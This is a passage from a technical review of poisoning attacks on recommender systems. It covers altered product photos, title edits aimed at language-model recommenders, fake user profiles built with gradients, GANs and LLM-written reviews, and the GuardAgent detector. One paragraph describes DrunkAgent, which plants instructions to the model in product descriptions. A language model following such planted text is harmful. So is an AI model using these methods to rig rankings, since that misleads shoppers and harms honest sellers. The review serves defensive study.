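Few sellers know a stranger's purchase history or would go to this trouble for one customer, so Cohen and colleagues also tried to reach the general population, using 200 invented accounts with one purchase each. Raising the product's score for one account often lowered it for others. The attack worked better when it concentrated on accounts that already ranked the product fairly high. With only the top 1 per cent of ranks visible, it put the product in the top 20 for about 1.6 per cent of users. That is far below the figures in the table, but it would be about 2,000 of the 127,055 people in the clothing data.

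The image attacks require quite different things of the attacker.

| Attack | What changes | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| AMR's training perturbation | Stored features | The recommender's parameters and write access to its features |
| TAaMR | Photograph | The extractor's weights |
| Adversarial item promotion, insider | Photograph | The trained user embeddings |
| Adversarial item promotion, expert | Photograph | The extractor's weights and a best-selling product |
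| Adversarial item promotion, semantic | Photograph | A best-selling product |
| Cohen and colleagues | Photograph | The extractor's weights, visible scores or ranks, and hundreds of uploads |

Later attacks do more than add faint noise. In 2024, Lijian Chen and colleagues published a version of adversarial item promotion that uses guided diffusion. A diffusion model generates a picture by removing noise in many small steps, and guidance steers those steps towards a goal, in this case a higher rank. Another 2024 attack, by Shiyi Yang and colleagues, hides the manipulation in the picture's style. *AUV-Fusion* (2025) combines altered pictures with manipulated user interactions, so a shop that checks only one of the two could miss the other.

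### Rewording a title for a language model

Some recommenders now describe the user's history and the available products in a prompt and have a large language model choose among the products. Product titles used to supply a few extra features, but in these systems they are a large part of the information the model has.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2027), in *GuardAgent*, set out the usual threat model. The attacker is a seller who can edit her own titles and descriptions. She can't see the model's parameters or design, but she can look up public data on products and purchases, query the recommender and read its recommendations. Her main aim is to raise the hit ratio of her product, and her second is to avoid notice. The edited text goes straight into the prompt, so the attack needs no retraining. (Reviews are text too, but posting fake ones takes fake accounts.)

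An attacker can't change a title in tiny steps, as they can a pixel's brightness, so they try whole edits and observe how the recommendations change. Yang and colleagues test six published methods that edit titles. Two change characters by misspelling words or inserting punctuation. Two replace words with synonyms or with other words that fit the context. Of the last two, one adds a few positive words to the end and the other has a language model rewrite the whole title. A seventh method, DrunkAgent, puts instructions to the model in the product description.

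Yang and colleagues count an edit as successful if the product ranks higher and reaches more users, but they don't report how far it rises. Their study therefore shows that such edits can work, but not how much a seller would gain. An edit that lifts a guitar from 900th to 850th place is a much smaller threat than one that lifts it into the top ten.

Sellers can also manipulate an item's text and images together. *Beyond Covers and Titles* (2026), a paper on recommending new items, cites VENOMREC, a poisoning attack that uses both against language-model recommenders.

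### Detecting the edits

GuardAgent uses a language model to detect manipulated titles. It begins with a short list of rules, such as a warning about exaggerated claims. During training, it receives pairs of titles, one original and one manipulated, and has to pick out the manipulated one. After it makes three mistakes, a language model compares the misjudged pairs and revises the rules. In use, the detector judges a single title using the rules and the three most similar training examples.

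Yang and colleagues used data on musical instruments from Amazon and businesses from Yelp. They kept only edits that successfully promoted a product and set aside 30 per cent of the data for testing. The table shows the percentage of manipulated titles each detector caught and the percentage of original titles it wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Amazon, caught | Amazon, false alarms | Yelp, caught | Yelp, false alarms |
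|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 32 | 2 | 17 | 0 |
| Language model with fixed rules | 75 | 8 | 48 | 0 |
| Language model with similar examples | 79 | 5 | 65 | 4 |
| Smaller model trained for the task | 60 | 8 | 64 | 4 |
| Perplexity test | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GuardAgent | 88 | 3 | 68 | 1 |

GuardAgent has the best overall results, though its detection rate on Yelp is only three percentage points higher than that of a language model with similar examples. It does worst on replaced words, especially on Yelp, where business names vary so much that an unusual word is not very surprising. Revising the rules after each mistake, instead of after three, cut accuracy on Amazon from 93 to 82 per cent, slightly below the 84 per cent achieved with fixed rules.

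Half of the titles in this kind of test are manipulated, which is far more than a shop would expect. If 100 of a shop's 10,000 titles were manipulated and the Amazon rates held, GuardAgent would catch 88 of them but also flag 297 unmanipulated ones, so more than three quarters of its alarms would be false. Yang and colleagues recommend human review for important decisions, and a shop would need to do a lot of it.

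The false-alarm rate also covers only original titles, so it leaves out the many honest sellers who ask a language model to improve their wording. Their titles may look just like the rewritten ones that GuardAgent learns to flag. It may also be unclear whether GuardAgent should flag them, since a seller trying to attract customers and one trying to attract the recommender could end up with the same words.

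Yang and colleagues also trained GuardAgent on the six title attacks and tested it on DrunkAgent, which was not in the training data. GuardAgent detected every case with almost no false alarms. However, DrunkAgent's text is full of commands and strange punctuation, which make it easier to spot than a well-chosen synonym. The attacks in the study were designed before GuardAgent existed, so none was built to evade its rules.

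### Would people notice?

Image studies mostly judge visibility by the size of the change. Tang and colleagues describe a perturbation of 0.007 as hardly perceptible. Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues limit the change to 4 or 8 levels and acknowledge that larger changes leave more visible marks, but they do not measure how the photograph looks. Liu and Larson's opening example uses ε = 32, which is four times the larger of those limits if the scale is the same.

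Cohen and colleagues use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local patterns in two pictures and equals 1 when they are identical. It averaged 0.965 after 10 steps, 0.942 after 20 and 0.914 after 30. They stopped at 20 based on both the index and their own visual judgment, because beyond that point noise became noticeable, mostly on the plain white backgrounds common in product photographs.

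All these measures compare the altered photograph with the original, but a customer sees only the altered one and can judge only whether it looks strange. Shops also do not require a new photograph to resemble the old one, so a seller could replace the picture completely. The small perturbation budgets in these studies therefore exclude many attacks that would look normal. A diffusion model, for example, could produce a natural picture that differs from the original in every pixel, and a shop could learn nothing about it from a limit on ε.

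A common measure for text is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the wording hard to predict. The perplexity test in the GuardAgent study caught 2 per cent of the manipulated titles on Amazon, although a third of the attack methods insert misspellings or stray punctuation that a careful reader would see. Ordinary product titles are also hard to predict, because they are lists of brands, sizes and accessories, so a threshold high enough to accept them also accepts most manipulated titles. Shoppers might take a misspelling for carelessness and still buy the product, but a list of commands to a computer in the description would probably put them off. A study with real shoppers could measure both reactions, which SSIM and perplexity cannot.

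## How are fake users designed?

A seller who opens fake accounts has to decide what each account buys and how many stars it gives. Early researchers made these choices with simple rules. Later researchers used optimisation to choose the purchases, or trained neural networks to imitate real customers.

### What goes into a fake profile

*Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines the usual terms for the parts of a fake profile. Every fake profile gives the target item the highest rating, or the lowest if the attacker wants to demote it. Selected items are the same in all the fake profiles and determine the kind of attack. Filler items differ from one profile to the next and make each account look like a real customer's. Each profile leaves the rest of the catalogue unrated.

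Suppose the shop's ratings run from 1 to 5 and average 3.5 overall. The kettle averages 4.4 and the toaster 2.1. The phone charger is the best-seller, and campers like the headlamp. The table shows one possible profile for each of the four classic attacks, with the kettle and the toaster as filler.

| Attack | Lantern (target) | Headlamp | Phone charger | Kettle | Toaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
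| Random | 5 | | | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | | | 4 | 2 |
| Bandwagon | 5 | | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Segment | 5 | 5 | | 1 | 1 |

The random attack draws each filler rating from a bell curve around the overall average rating, while the average attack centers the curve on each item's average. The bandwagon attack adds top ratings for the most popular items. The segment attack gives top ratings to items that a chosen group likes and the lowest rating to the filler items.

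If the shop records only purchases, the random and average attacks become the same, and fake users in a segment attack can no longer give low ratings.

These rules suit older recommenders that look for similar users or similar items. A user-based system predicts Ana's rating from customers whose ratings resemble hers. Many real customers like the best-sellers, so a bandwagon profile resembles many of them. An item-based system treats two items as similar if the same people rate them alike. In the segment profiles, the lantern and the headlamp always get a 5 while the filler gets a 1, so the system starts recommending the lantern to people who like the headlamp. Lin and colleagues note that the random, average and bandwagon attacks work poorly against item-based systems, while the segment attack is one of the few that work well.

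The rules take little knowledge to apply, but they don't adapt to the recommender. Profiles built from one rule also tend to resemble each other, which helps a shop find them.

### Choosing profiles by optimisation

An optimised attack searches for the fake purchases that work best. The search is difficult because the attacker chooses the purchases, but the result depends on what the shop recommends after retraining. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, write this as a problem with two levels:

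$$\min_{\hat X}\ L_{\text{adv}}(R_{\theta^*}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \big[L_{\text{train}}(X, R_\theta) + L_{\text{train}}(\hat X, \hat R_\theta)\big]$$

$X$ is the table of real purchases, and $\hat X$ is the table of fake ones. The recommender has parameters $\theta$, and $R_\theta$ and $\hat R_\theta$ are its scores for real and fake users. The left expression is the attacker's loss, which is computed only from the real users' scores. The right expression describes the shop retraining the recommender on both tables.

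To promote item $k$, Tang and colleagues use this loss, where $r_{ui}$ is user $u$'s score for item $i$:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\sum_{u}\log\frac{e^{r_{uk}}}{\sum_i e^{r_{ui}}}$$

Suppose a customer's scores are 1.0 and 0.9 for two other products and 0.5 for the lantern. The fraction is then 0.24, and the customer adds 1.42 to the loss. If the lantern's score rises to 1.2, the fraction becomes 0.39 and the customer adds 0.94.

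The attacker cannot try every possible set of profiles. Tang and colleagues' main experiment has 131 accounts and 14,000 items, which means about 1.8 million yes-or-no choices about whether an account purchases an item. The attacker therefore relaxes the problem by treating each purchase as a number that can change gradually.

1. Start with some initial fake profiles.
2. Train a surrogate model on the real and fake purchases.
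3. Compute the attacker's loss from the real users' scores.
4. Compute how the loss would change with each entry in the fake profiles.
5. Move every entry a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then turn it back into a 0 or a 1.
6. Return to step 2.

In one experiment, Tang and colleagues counted any entry of at least 0.2 as a purchase. The threshold matters because an entry that rises from 0 to only 0.1 returns to 0. They suggest choosing it by trial and error.

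### Taking a gradient through retraining

Step 4 is the hard part. By the chain rule, the gradient is

$$\nabla_{\hat X} L_{\text{adv}} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \hat X} + \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta^*}\cdot\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \hat X}$$

The direct term, before the plus sign, is the effect of a fake purchase on real users' scores if the model's parameters stay fixed. In matrix factorisation trained by small gradient steps, this term is zero, because Ana's score for the lantern is the product of her embedding and the lantern's, and the fake purchase is not part of that calculation. The whole effect comes through the retraining term.

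A single-step attack on the embeddings (FGSM) needs only the factor $\partial L/\partial\theta$, where $L$ is the attacker's chosen loss, and moves the embeddings once along that gradient. A fake-user attack also needs $\partial\theta^*/\partial\hat X$, which describes how training turns a purchase into a change in the embeddings. This limits the attack to changes that purchases could cause, but it takes much more computation. In one small experiment, Tang and colleagues updated the fake profiles 50 times, with 100 training steps before each update.

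Unrolling is a way to compute the retraining term by working backwards through the training steps. Suppose an item's embedding is a single number $q$. One real customer and one fake customer have rated the item, and their own embeddings are both fixed at 1, so the model predicts $q$ for each of them. The real rating is $r$ and the fake one is $x$. With squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, each training step is

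$$q \leftarrow q + 0.2\,(r-q) + 0.2\,(x-q)$$

Each extra star in $x$ raises the final $q$ by 0.5, because $q$ settles at the average of $r$ and $x$. Adding up the contributions of the individual steps gives the same result. The last step contributes 0.2. The step before it also contributed 0.2, but the last step kept only 60 per cent of the old $q$, so 0.12 of that remains. Two steps together give 0.32, five give 0.46, and all of them give 0.5.

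The attacker must store the model's parameters at every step she counts, so memory and computing time grow with the number of steps. In this example, stopping early only makes the gradient too small, but with thousands of embeddings it can also change the gradient's direction.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, used a shortcut in what, by Deldjoo and colleagues' dating, was the first optimised attack on a factorisation recommender. Li and colleagues attacked a model that learns by alternating: it solves for the item vectors with the user vectors fixed, then for the user vectors with the item vectors fixed, and so on. Once training has converged, each item vector is the solution of a small equation. They differentiate that equation to find how the vector $q_j$ responds to a rating $\hat x_{ij}$ from fake user $i$:

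$$\frac{\partial q_j}{\partial \hat x_{ij}} \approx \Big(\lambda I + \sum_{u} p_u p_u^{\top}\Big)^{-1} p_i$$

The sum is over all the real and fake users who rated item $j$, and λ is the penalty on large values. In the example above, with λ = 0, the formula gives 1/(1+1) = 0.5 without any unrolling. This result is exact only because the customers' embeddings are fixed. In a real system they would adjust to the new item vector, and the item vectors would then change again. The formula leaves out these later adjustments.

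Li and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the algorithm and its parameters. In the basic version of their attack, each fake user rates a random set of items, and the attack optimises only the ratings. They tested it on MovieLens data with 138,000 users and 27,000 films. The optimised ratings worked better than random ones, both at distorting predictions in general and at raising the predicted ratings of a chosen film. The system they attacked predicts star ratings rather than producing ranked lists. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, claim to present the first poisoning attack on matrix factorisation systems that produce ranked lists.

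### How much does a more exact gradient help?

Tang and colleagues (not the team that built AMR) objected that researchers had tested the earlier optimised attacks only on the model used to design them, and that the attacks were weaker than they could have been because they "completely ignored" the retraining term. "Completely" is too strong for Li and colleagues' attack, since its formula includes the response of the item vectors, though not that of the users' vectors.

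To measure the effect, Tang and colleagues first built an artificial dataset with 900 real users, 100 fake users and 300 items. The recommender was WRMF (weighted regularised matrix factorisation), which learns to output 1 for purchases and 0 for blanks but gives purchases more weight. The target item appeared in the top ten for 56.8 per cent of real users when the attack unrolled all 100 training steps, and for 36.8 per cent when it unrolled only five. The full attack hardly changed the recommender's accuracy on held-out purchases. The attacker had great advantages, because the surrogate was identical to the system under attack and one account in ten was fake.

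Tang and colleagues designed fake profiles using several surrogate models and tested them on six recommenders, including Mult-VAE and an item-based system. Their main experiment used check-in data from Gowalla, with about 13,100 users and 14,000 places. The attacker added 131 fake users to promote five places. They measured the share of real users who had at least one of the five in their top 50 recommendations.

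Profiles designed on WRMF with the last 10 per cent of training unrolled worked well against all six. Profiles designed with the older gradient method, on a WRMF model trained with alternating updates, did much worse in most cases. The more exact gradient therefore seems better, although the two surrogates were also trained differently.

Another surrogate in the same paper, ItemAE, allows a cleaner comparison of attacks with and without unrolling. It is an autoencoder, a model that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Its input is an item's whole column of purchases, including fake ones, so the direct term is not zero and the attack can run even without unrolling. On the artificial data, unrolling helped a good deal, though unrolling every step was not the best choice. On Gowalla, it mostly brought no improvement, even when the attacked recommender was ItemAE itself. The benefit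 of a more exact gradient therefore depends on the surrogate and the data.

The next table shows the WRMF attack's results for places of different popularity. Each cell gives the percentage of real users who saw one of the five places before and after the attack.

| Popularity of the five places | WRMF | NCF | Mult-VAE | Item-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 10.14 → 14.05 | 11.77 → 12.54 | 9.57 → 16.82 | 14.98 → 25.54 |
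| Next 20% | 3.45 → 5.90 | 2.87 → 5.77 | 2.25 → 3.71 | 2.18 → 8.07 |
| Next 25% | 0.70 → 2.87 | 1.06 → 2.64 | 0.93 → 1.23 | 1.67 → 2.27 |
| Bottom 50% | 0.05 → 1.83 | 0.18 → 1.75 | 0.25 → 1.14 | 0.69 → 1.94 |

(NCF, neural collaborative filtering, replaces the dot product with a neural network.)

Tang and colleagues conclude that the attack is less effective for unpopular items. In percentage points that is mostly true, although against NCF the least popular places gained more than the most popular ones. A seller with an obscure product may still consider the attack effective, because against WRMF it increased exposure of the least popular places more than thirtyfold, with 131 fake accounts reaching about 230 additional real users.

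A profile tuned to one surrogate may still work less well against other recommenders. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* tested RevAdv, a later name for Tang and colleagues' attack, on MovieLens 1M with WRMF as the surrogate. The attack raised the target items' HR@10 by 32 per cent against WRMF, but by only 16 per cent against BPR and 22 per cent against LightGCN.

The remedy that *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* proposes combines the two kinds of gradient:

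$$\min_{\hat X}\ \max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*+\Delta)$$

Each time the surrogate is retrained, *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* takes one gradient step in the surrogate's parameters, in the direction that most weakens the attack. It then improves the fake profiles against this altered model, which stands in for the unknown system. The paper reports better transfer on three datasets, but it isn't obvious why the method should work, because small changes to a matrix factorisation model produce another matrix factorisation model, not one with LightGCN's architecture.

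### Imitating real customers

An attacker who considers only the attack's effect may create fake profiles that look strange. In Li and colleagues' basic attack, fake users rate random films, whereas real people mostly rate popular ones. A standard statistical test could tell the two groups apart.

Their second version therefore favours fake ratings $\hat x_{ij}$ that are close to each film's real average $\xi_j$. It draws profiles with probability proportional to

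$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{i,j}\frac{(\hat x_{ij}-\xi_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2} + \beta R\Big)$$

Here $\sigma_j$ is the spread of the film's real ratings, and $R$ measures how well the attack achieves its goal. Raising β strengthens the attack but makes the profiles look less ordinary. At β = 0.6 the attack was slightly weaker, and the same test no longer detected a difference (p ≈ 0.7), though a different test might have.

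#### Learning to generate profiles

In *Adversarial Recommendation*, Christakopoulou and Banerjee (2018) trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce fake user profiles. A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. The generator makes fake examples, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones.

One attack used a network designed for images, so each user's ratings of 3,706 films were arranged as a picture of 34 by 109 pixels. This is an odd fit because neighbouring films in the picture may have nothing in common except their place in a list, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually belong to the same object.

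Christakopoulou and Banerjee found almost no distance between the distributions of real and fake ratings for each film. A small distance is easy to achieve, however, because they count a blank as a rating value and about 95.5 per cent of the entries in MovieLens 1M are blank. On one of their two scales, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), accounts that had rated nothing would score about 0.045.

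The generator only makes profiles look real. To make them effective, Christakopoulou and Banerjee then adjust them by trial. They change the table of fake profiles $Z$ slightly in each of $K$ directions $Z^{(h)}$, briefly retrain the recommender after each change, and see how the attacker's loss $f$ responds:

$$\nabla f(Z) \approx \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{h=1}^{K}\big(f(Z+\alpha Z^{(h)}) - f(Z)\big)\,Z^{(h)}$$

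This estimate needs only $K+1$ short retrainings per update and no derivatives of the training process. The 2018 method accounts for retraining, although Tang and colleagues include a 2019 paper by the same two researchers among the work that ignored it.

In most of the tests, an attacker who knew the recommender's design used 64 fake users to try to demote an item. The attacker removed a film from the top of one user's list in 134 of 135 attempts, and pushed it out of the top ten for 53 of 55 users. Lowering a film's average predicted rating across all users who had not rated it was much harder. The attack achieved the intended one-star drop for only 6 of 29 films, and for another 6 the average did not fall at all.

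Attacking one well-chosen user also affected predictions for others. When the attack lowered the predicted rating of *The Joy Luck Club* for the user expected to like it most, the predictions for the five most interested users fell by 8 on average. Ratings only run from 0 to 5, so the recommender must have produced predictions far outside the scale. Such a model may be unusually easy to disturb.

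#### Starting from a real profile

AUSH, the attack that Lin and colleagues designed, builds each fake user from a real user's profile instead of random noise. It copies some of the real user's ratings as filler, uses a generator to produce ratings for the selected items, and gives the target item the highest rating.

The generator's training combines three losses. A discriminator penalises profiles that look fake. The reconstruction loss penalises selected-item ratings that differ from the real user's, and the shilling loss penalises any that fall below the maximum. If the real user gave the headlamp 2 stars, the reconstruction loss favours 2 and the shilling loss favours 5. Lin and colleagues add these two losses with equal weight, so together they favour 3.5, which is again a compromise between realism and effect.

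None of AUSH's three losses involves a recommender, so AUSH never computes the effect of retraining. It relies on the same associations between items as the bandwagon and segment attacks.

Lin and colleagues tested it on MovieLens 100K with 50 fake users, about 5 per cent of the users. The table shows the percentage of real users with the target in their top ten. NMF is a classic form of matrix factorisation, and NNMF is a neural version.

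| Attack | NMF, random targets | NMF, rarely rated targets | NNMF, random targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUSH | 18.5 | 50.6 | 17.0 |
| Average | 17.9 | 44.2 | 11.1 |
| Bandwagon | 12.6 | 49.0 | 3.1 |
| Random | 10.0 | 52.8 | 4.1 |
| Segment | 3.8 | 34.5 | 0.7 |
| Image-style GAN | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

AUSH clearly outperforms the other attacks only against the neural model. Against NMF, the average attack is almost as good for random targets, and the random attack is slightly better for rarely rated targets. On a dataset of Amazon car products, the segment attack reached about twice as many NMF users as AUSH did.

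The GAN in the last row uses the network from Christakopoulou and Banerjee's attack, apparently without the adjustment that follows it. Its failure shows that realistic profiles are not enough to promote an item, but the full attack might still work.

Lin and colleagues also say that AUSH has a much stronger effect on users who already like the selected items, which would help a seller take customers from a competitor. Against NMF on MovieLens, the target reached 25.4 per cent of these users and 18.5 per cent of users overall. But against NNMF, it reached a smaller share of these users than of users overall on all three datasets.

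### Adding written reviews

Many shops ask for a written review with each rating, so a fake user who leaves only star ratings may look suspicious. Some recommenders also use the text of reviews. DeepCoNN, for example, represents a user by the reviews they have written and an item by the reviews it has received. A fake review of an item therefore becomes part of the data DeepCoNN uses to score that item for every user.

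RAGAN, the attack in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, produces both ratings and reviews. It begins with real profiles of people who bought products similar to the target but not the target itself. An autoencoder reconstructs their ratings, and the attack keeps the filler ratings that stay closest to the original profile. It then writes a review for each rated product.

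1. Find products whose photographs resemble that of the product under review.
2. Collect real reviews of these products that gave the same number of stars.
3. Prefer reviews of the most similar products and, for each product, those closest to its description, which tend to mention specific features. Keep three, all from different customers.
4. Give these examples to a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash), together with the product's details and a randomly chosen style, such as that of a buyer who cares mostly about price.

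The examples are meant to keep the model from writing general praise that could apply to almost any product, as it tended to do without them. Such praise makes the fake reviews resemble each other and gives a text-based recommender little information about the item.

During training, RAGAN checks its profiles against a surrogate recommender that uses reviews and a detector for fake users. A weight λ sets the balance between promoting the target and evading the detector.

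The tests used two sets of Amazon products and a sample of Yelp businesses. The table gives results for Amazon musical instruments, a dataset with 1,429 users and 900 products, as the percentage of real users with the target in their top ten. The attacker added fake users equal to 3 per cent of the real ones, or about 43 accounts with seven ratings each. R-Trojan, an earlier attack by the same team, writes its reviews with GPT-2, a much older language model.

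| Recommender | Reads reviews | R-Trojan | RAGAN without examples | RAGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | No | 55.3 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| NCF | No | 33.8 | 35.3 | 42.1 |
| LightGCN | No | 18.6 | 19.7 | 25.7 |
| DeepCoNN | Yes | 39.9 | 40.6 | 56.2 |
| DeepCoNN++ | Yes | 58.4 | 60.8 | 74.4 |

(DeepCoNN++ is the surrogate that RAGAN trains against, so the attacker has full knowledge of it.)

Most of RAGAN's improvement over R-Trojan comes from the retrieved examples. Without them, RAGAN is barely ahead, even though its language model is far more capable. The gain is largest for DeepCoNN, where the examples add more than 15 percentage points. With only about seven fake accounts, RAGAN put the target in the top ten recommendations for 33 per cent of DeepCoNN's users, compared with 12 per cent for R-Trojan.

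The gains in the first three rows are harder to explain. WRMF, NCF and LightGCN don't use the reviews, so better text cannot affect them directly. The better reviews must have changed the ratings in the fake profiles, presumably through feedback from the surrogate during training. The study attributes the gains to detailed reviews helping the attack reach more users with similar tastes, but doesn't explain how this would happen in a system that doesn't use text.

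The experiments also partly show how much realism weakens the attack. When the team set λ to 0, so that training aimed only to fool the detector, the share of WRMF users reached fell from 63.1 to 46.7 per cent, and for DeepCoNN it fell from 56.2 to 30.2 per cent. The paper does not report results for the opposite extreme, with no attempt at concealment, so it's unclear how much realism weakens RAGAN in its normal setting.

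The evidence that the profiles are hard to spot is also indirect. RAGAN's reviews had lower perplexity than R-Trojan's, and its profiles were mixed in with real ones on a plot. But the plot used representations from RAGAN's own detector, which the attack was trained to fool. The team ran no independent detector, arguing that existing ones use only ratings, but those could still have checked the ratings in the fake profiles.

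The ten attacks compared with RAGAN include Li and colleagues' basic attack and AUSH, but not Tang and colleagues' attack. The results therefore don't show whether adding reviews helps an attacker more than computing a better gradient through retraining, or whether combining the two would help more than either alone.

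## How much does the attacker need to know?

Nearly every attack described so far needs some information about the recommender. Li and colleagues' attack needs the algorithm and its parameters, AUSH needs real customers' ratings, and Cohen and colleagues' attack needs a product's rank. Papers usually label these requirements white-box, grey-box or black-box, but the same label can cover quite different attackers.

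### Conflicting labels

The white-box attacker in *RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) has all the training data and knows the model's structure and parameters. The grey-box attacker has part of the training data and knows nothing about the model. The black-box attacker has no training data or knowledge of the model, but controls a few spy accounts and can see what the system recommends to them.

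*Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines grey-box and black-box attackers only by what they know about the model. A grey-box attacker knows the algorithm but not its parameters, and a black-box attacker knows neither. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021), a grey-box attacker has all the training data and knows the algorithm, but does not know the internal structure of the neural network.

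In *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2024), the black-box attacker sees every recorded interaction but knows nothing about the model. The paper has no grey-box category. RecAD's grey-box attacker knows less than this black-box attacker, because neither knows the model and RecAD's attacker sees only part of the data.

Labels for attacker knowledge can vary even within a paper. RecAD lists the random attack as white-box in its results but calls it a low-knowledge method in its text. It also lists WGAN, an attack based on a generative adversarial network, as white-box in one table and grey-box in another. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker with no access to the model's parameters or training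 data, yet one step of the attack uses historical logs to find items that the same people choose.

The table below lists each kind of knowledge separately for the cases above and for two from *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, by Fang, Gong and Liu. In the table, "Settings" means choices made before training, such as the number of values in an embedding.

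| Attacker | Data | Algorithm | Settings and parameters | Outputs | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, full knowledge | All ratings | Known | Settings known | Not used | None |
| Fang and colleagues, partial knowledge | Ratings nearest the target | Known | Embedding size unknown | Not used | None |
| Huang and colleagues, white-box | All ratings | Known | Settings known | Not used | None |
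| Huang and colleagues, grey-box | All ratings | Known | Network structure unknown | Not used | None |
| RecAD, grey-box | 20% in the experiments | Unknown | Unknown | Not used | None |
| RecAD, black-box | None | Unknown | Unknown | Spy accounts' lists | Needed |
| Wang, Yin and colleagues, black-box | All interactions | Unknown | Unknown | Not used | None |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | Historical logs | Unknown | Unknown | Top of the list | "Limited" |

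Even the best-informed attackers in this table don't need the learned embeddings. If they have the data and the settings, they can train a close copy of the recommender.

Cheng and colleagues also list whether each of about 20 published attacks requires data, model or parameters. They mark nearly all of these attacks as needing the target system's data, including PoisonRec, which their text presents as a black-box attack.

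### Hiding most of the ratings

Huang and colleagues tested how much less effective an attack is when the attacker sees only 30 per cent of the ratings. They attacked NeuMF, which combines matrix factorisation with a neural network, on MovieLens 1M. The attacker added 302 fake users, equal to 5 per cent of the number of real users. Their own attack trains a copy of the recommender, adjusts the copy until it favours the target film, and fills each fake profile with the films the copy predicts for that user.

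The table shows the target's HR@10 as a percentage, averaged over randomly chosen targets. The attacker sees some of each user's ratings in the middle column, and all the ratings of some users in the last column.

| Attack | All ratings | 30% of the ratings | 30% of the users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Random | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Bandwagon | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Li and colleagues' attack | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
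| Huang and colleagues' attack | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

With access to all the ratings, Huang and colleagues' attack reached about 60 of the 6,040 users, about ten of whom would have seen the film anyway. With 30 per cent of the ratings, it reached 55 or 56, losing about a tenth of its gain. With the same reduction, Li and colleagues' attack lost about half of its gain, and the bandwagon attack lost about a third.

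Seeing fewer ratings does not weaken the random attack, because it picks films at random. Li and colleagues' attack computes its fake ratings from a matrix factorisation model, which gets worse when most of the ratings are missing. The bandwagon attack needs to know which films are popular. When a dataset has star ratings, Huang and colleagues measure popularity by average score, so with fewer ratings an obscure film can more easily rank first on one or two perfect scores.

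That doesn't fully explain the bandwagon result. A bandwagon attacker who knows nothing about popularity is a random attacker, and should reach about 0.69 per cent of users instead of 0.57 or 0.60. The difference is only five to seven users, so it may be due to chance.

Thirty per cent of MovieLens 1M is still about 300,000 ratings, or 50 per user. The whole Amazon music dataset that Fang and colleagues used has only 88,639 ratings, about ten per user. An attacker who saw 30 per cent of that would have about three ratings per user, and might do much worse.

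Fang and colleagues gave their attacker a more useful selection of data, choosing the visible ratings by working outwards from the target item. The lantern seller, for example, could open her own product's page and note everyone who has rated it. She would then visit their profiles to record what else they rated, move on to other people who rated those products, and stop when she had collected her quota.

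This suits their attack, which concentrates on the 400 real users who most affect the target's predicted ratings. It finds them with an influence function, which estimates, without retraining the model, how a prediction would change if one rating were removed. The table gives HR@10 in per cent for two numbers of fake users when the attacker has full knowledge. SGLD is the version of Li and colleagues' attack that imitates real ratings.

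| Attack | Music, 0.5% fake users | Music, 3% | Yelp, 0.5% | Yelp, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Li and colleagues, basic | 9.45 | 36.81 | 16.23 | 49.24 |
| Li and colleagues, SGLD | 10.21 | 35.87 | 17.57 | 51.31 |
| Fang and colleagues, all users | 13.55 | 40.15 | 23.04 | 53.16 |
| Fang and colleagues, 400 influential users | 15.21 | 41.72 | 22.62 | 54.29 |

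In the partial-data test, with 3 per cent fake users, the attack grew stronger as the attacker saw more ratings, and it outperformed SGLD throughout. Guessing the wrong embedding size made little difference. Fang and colleagues published these results only as curves, so the results can't be compared directly with Huang and colleagues' percentages. Their selection method also has no starting point for a new product that nobody has rated.

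The choice of recommender and dataset seems to matter far more than the attacker's knowledge. With full data and 5 per cent fake users, Li and colleagues' basic attack reached 57 per cent of users in the music experiment, but only 0.6 per cent in Huang and colleagues' experiment on MovieLens 1M. Fang and colleagues' recommender learns only from existing ratings. An average item in the music data has about six ratings, so 442 fake five-star ratings can give it a high predicted rating for every user. NeuMF also learns to predict 0 for films that a user hasn't rated, which probably limits the effect of the fake ratings.

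RecAD includes three attacks that use only 20 per cent of the data and no information about the model: AUSH, its successor Legup, and AIA, the library's name for Tang and colleagues' attack. On MovieLens 1M they raised HR@10 from 0.50 per cent to 0.71, 0.94 and 0.78 per cent respectively, while the best attack labelled white-box reached 0.69 per cent. The white-box attacks in the comparison were mostly simple rules that make little use of the attacker's knowledge, so this result doesn't show that such knowledge is useless. AIA and Legup both generally improved when given more data.

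### Training a copy of the recommender

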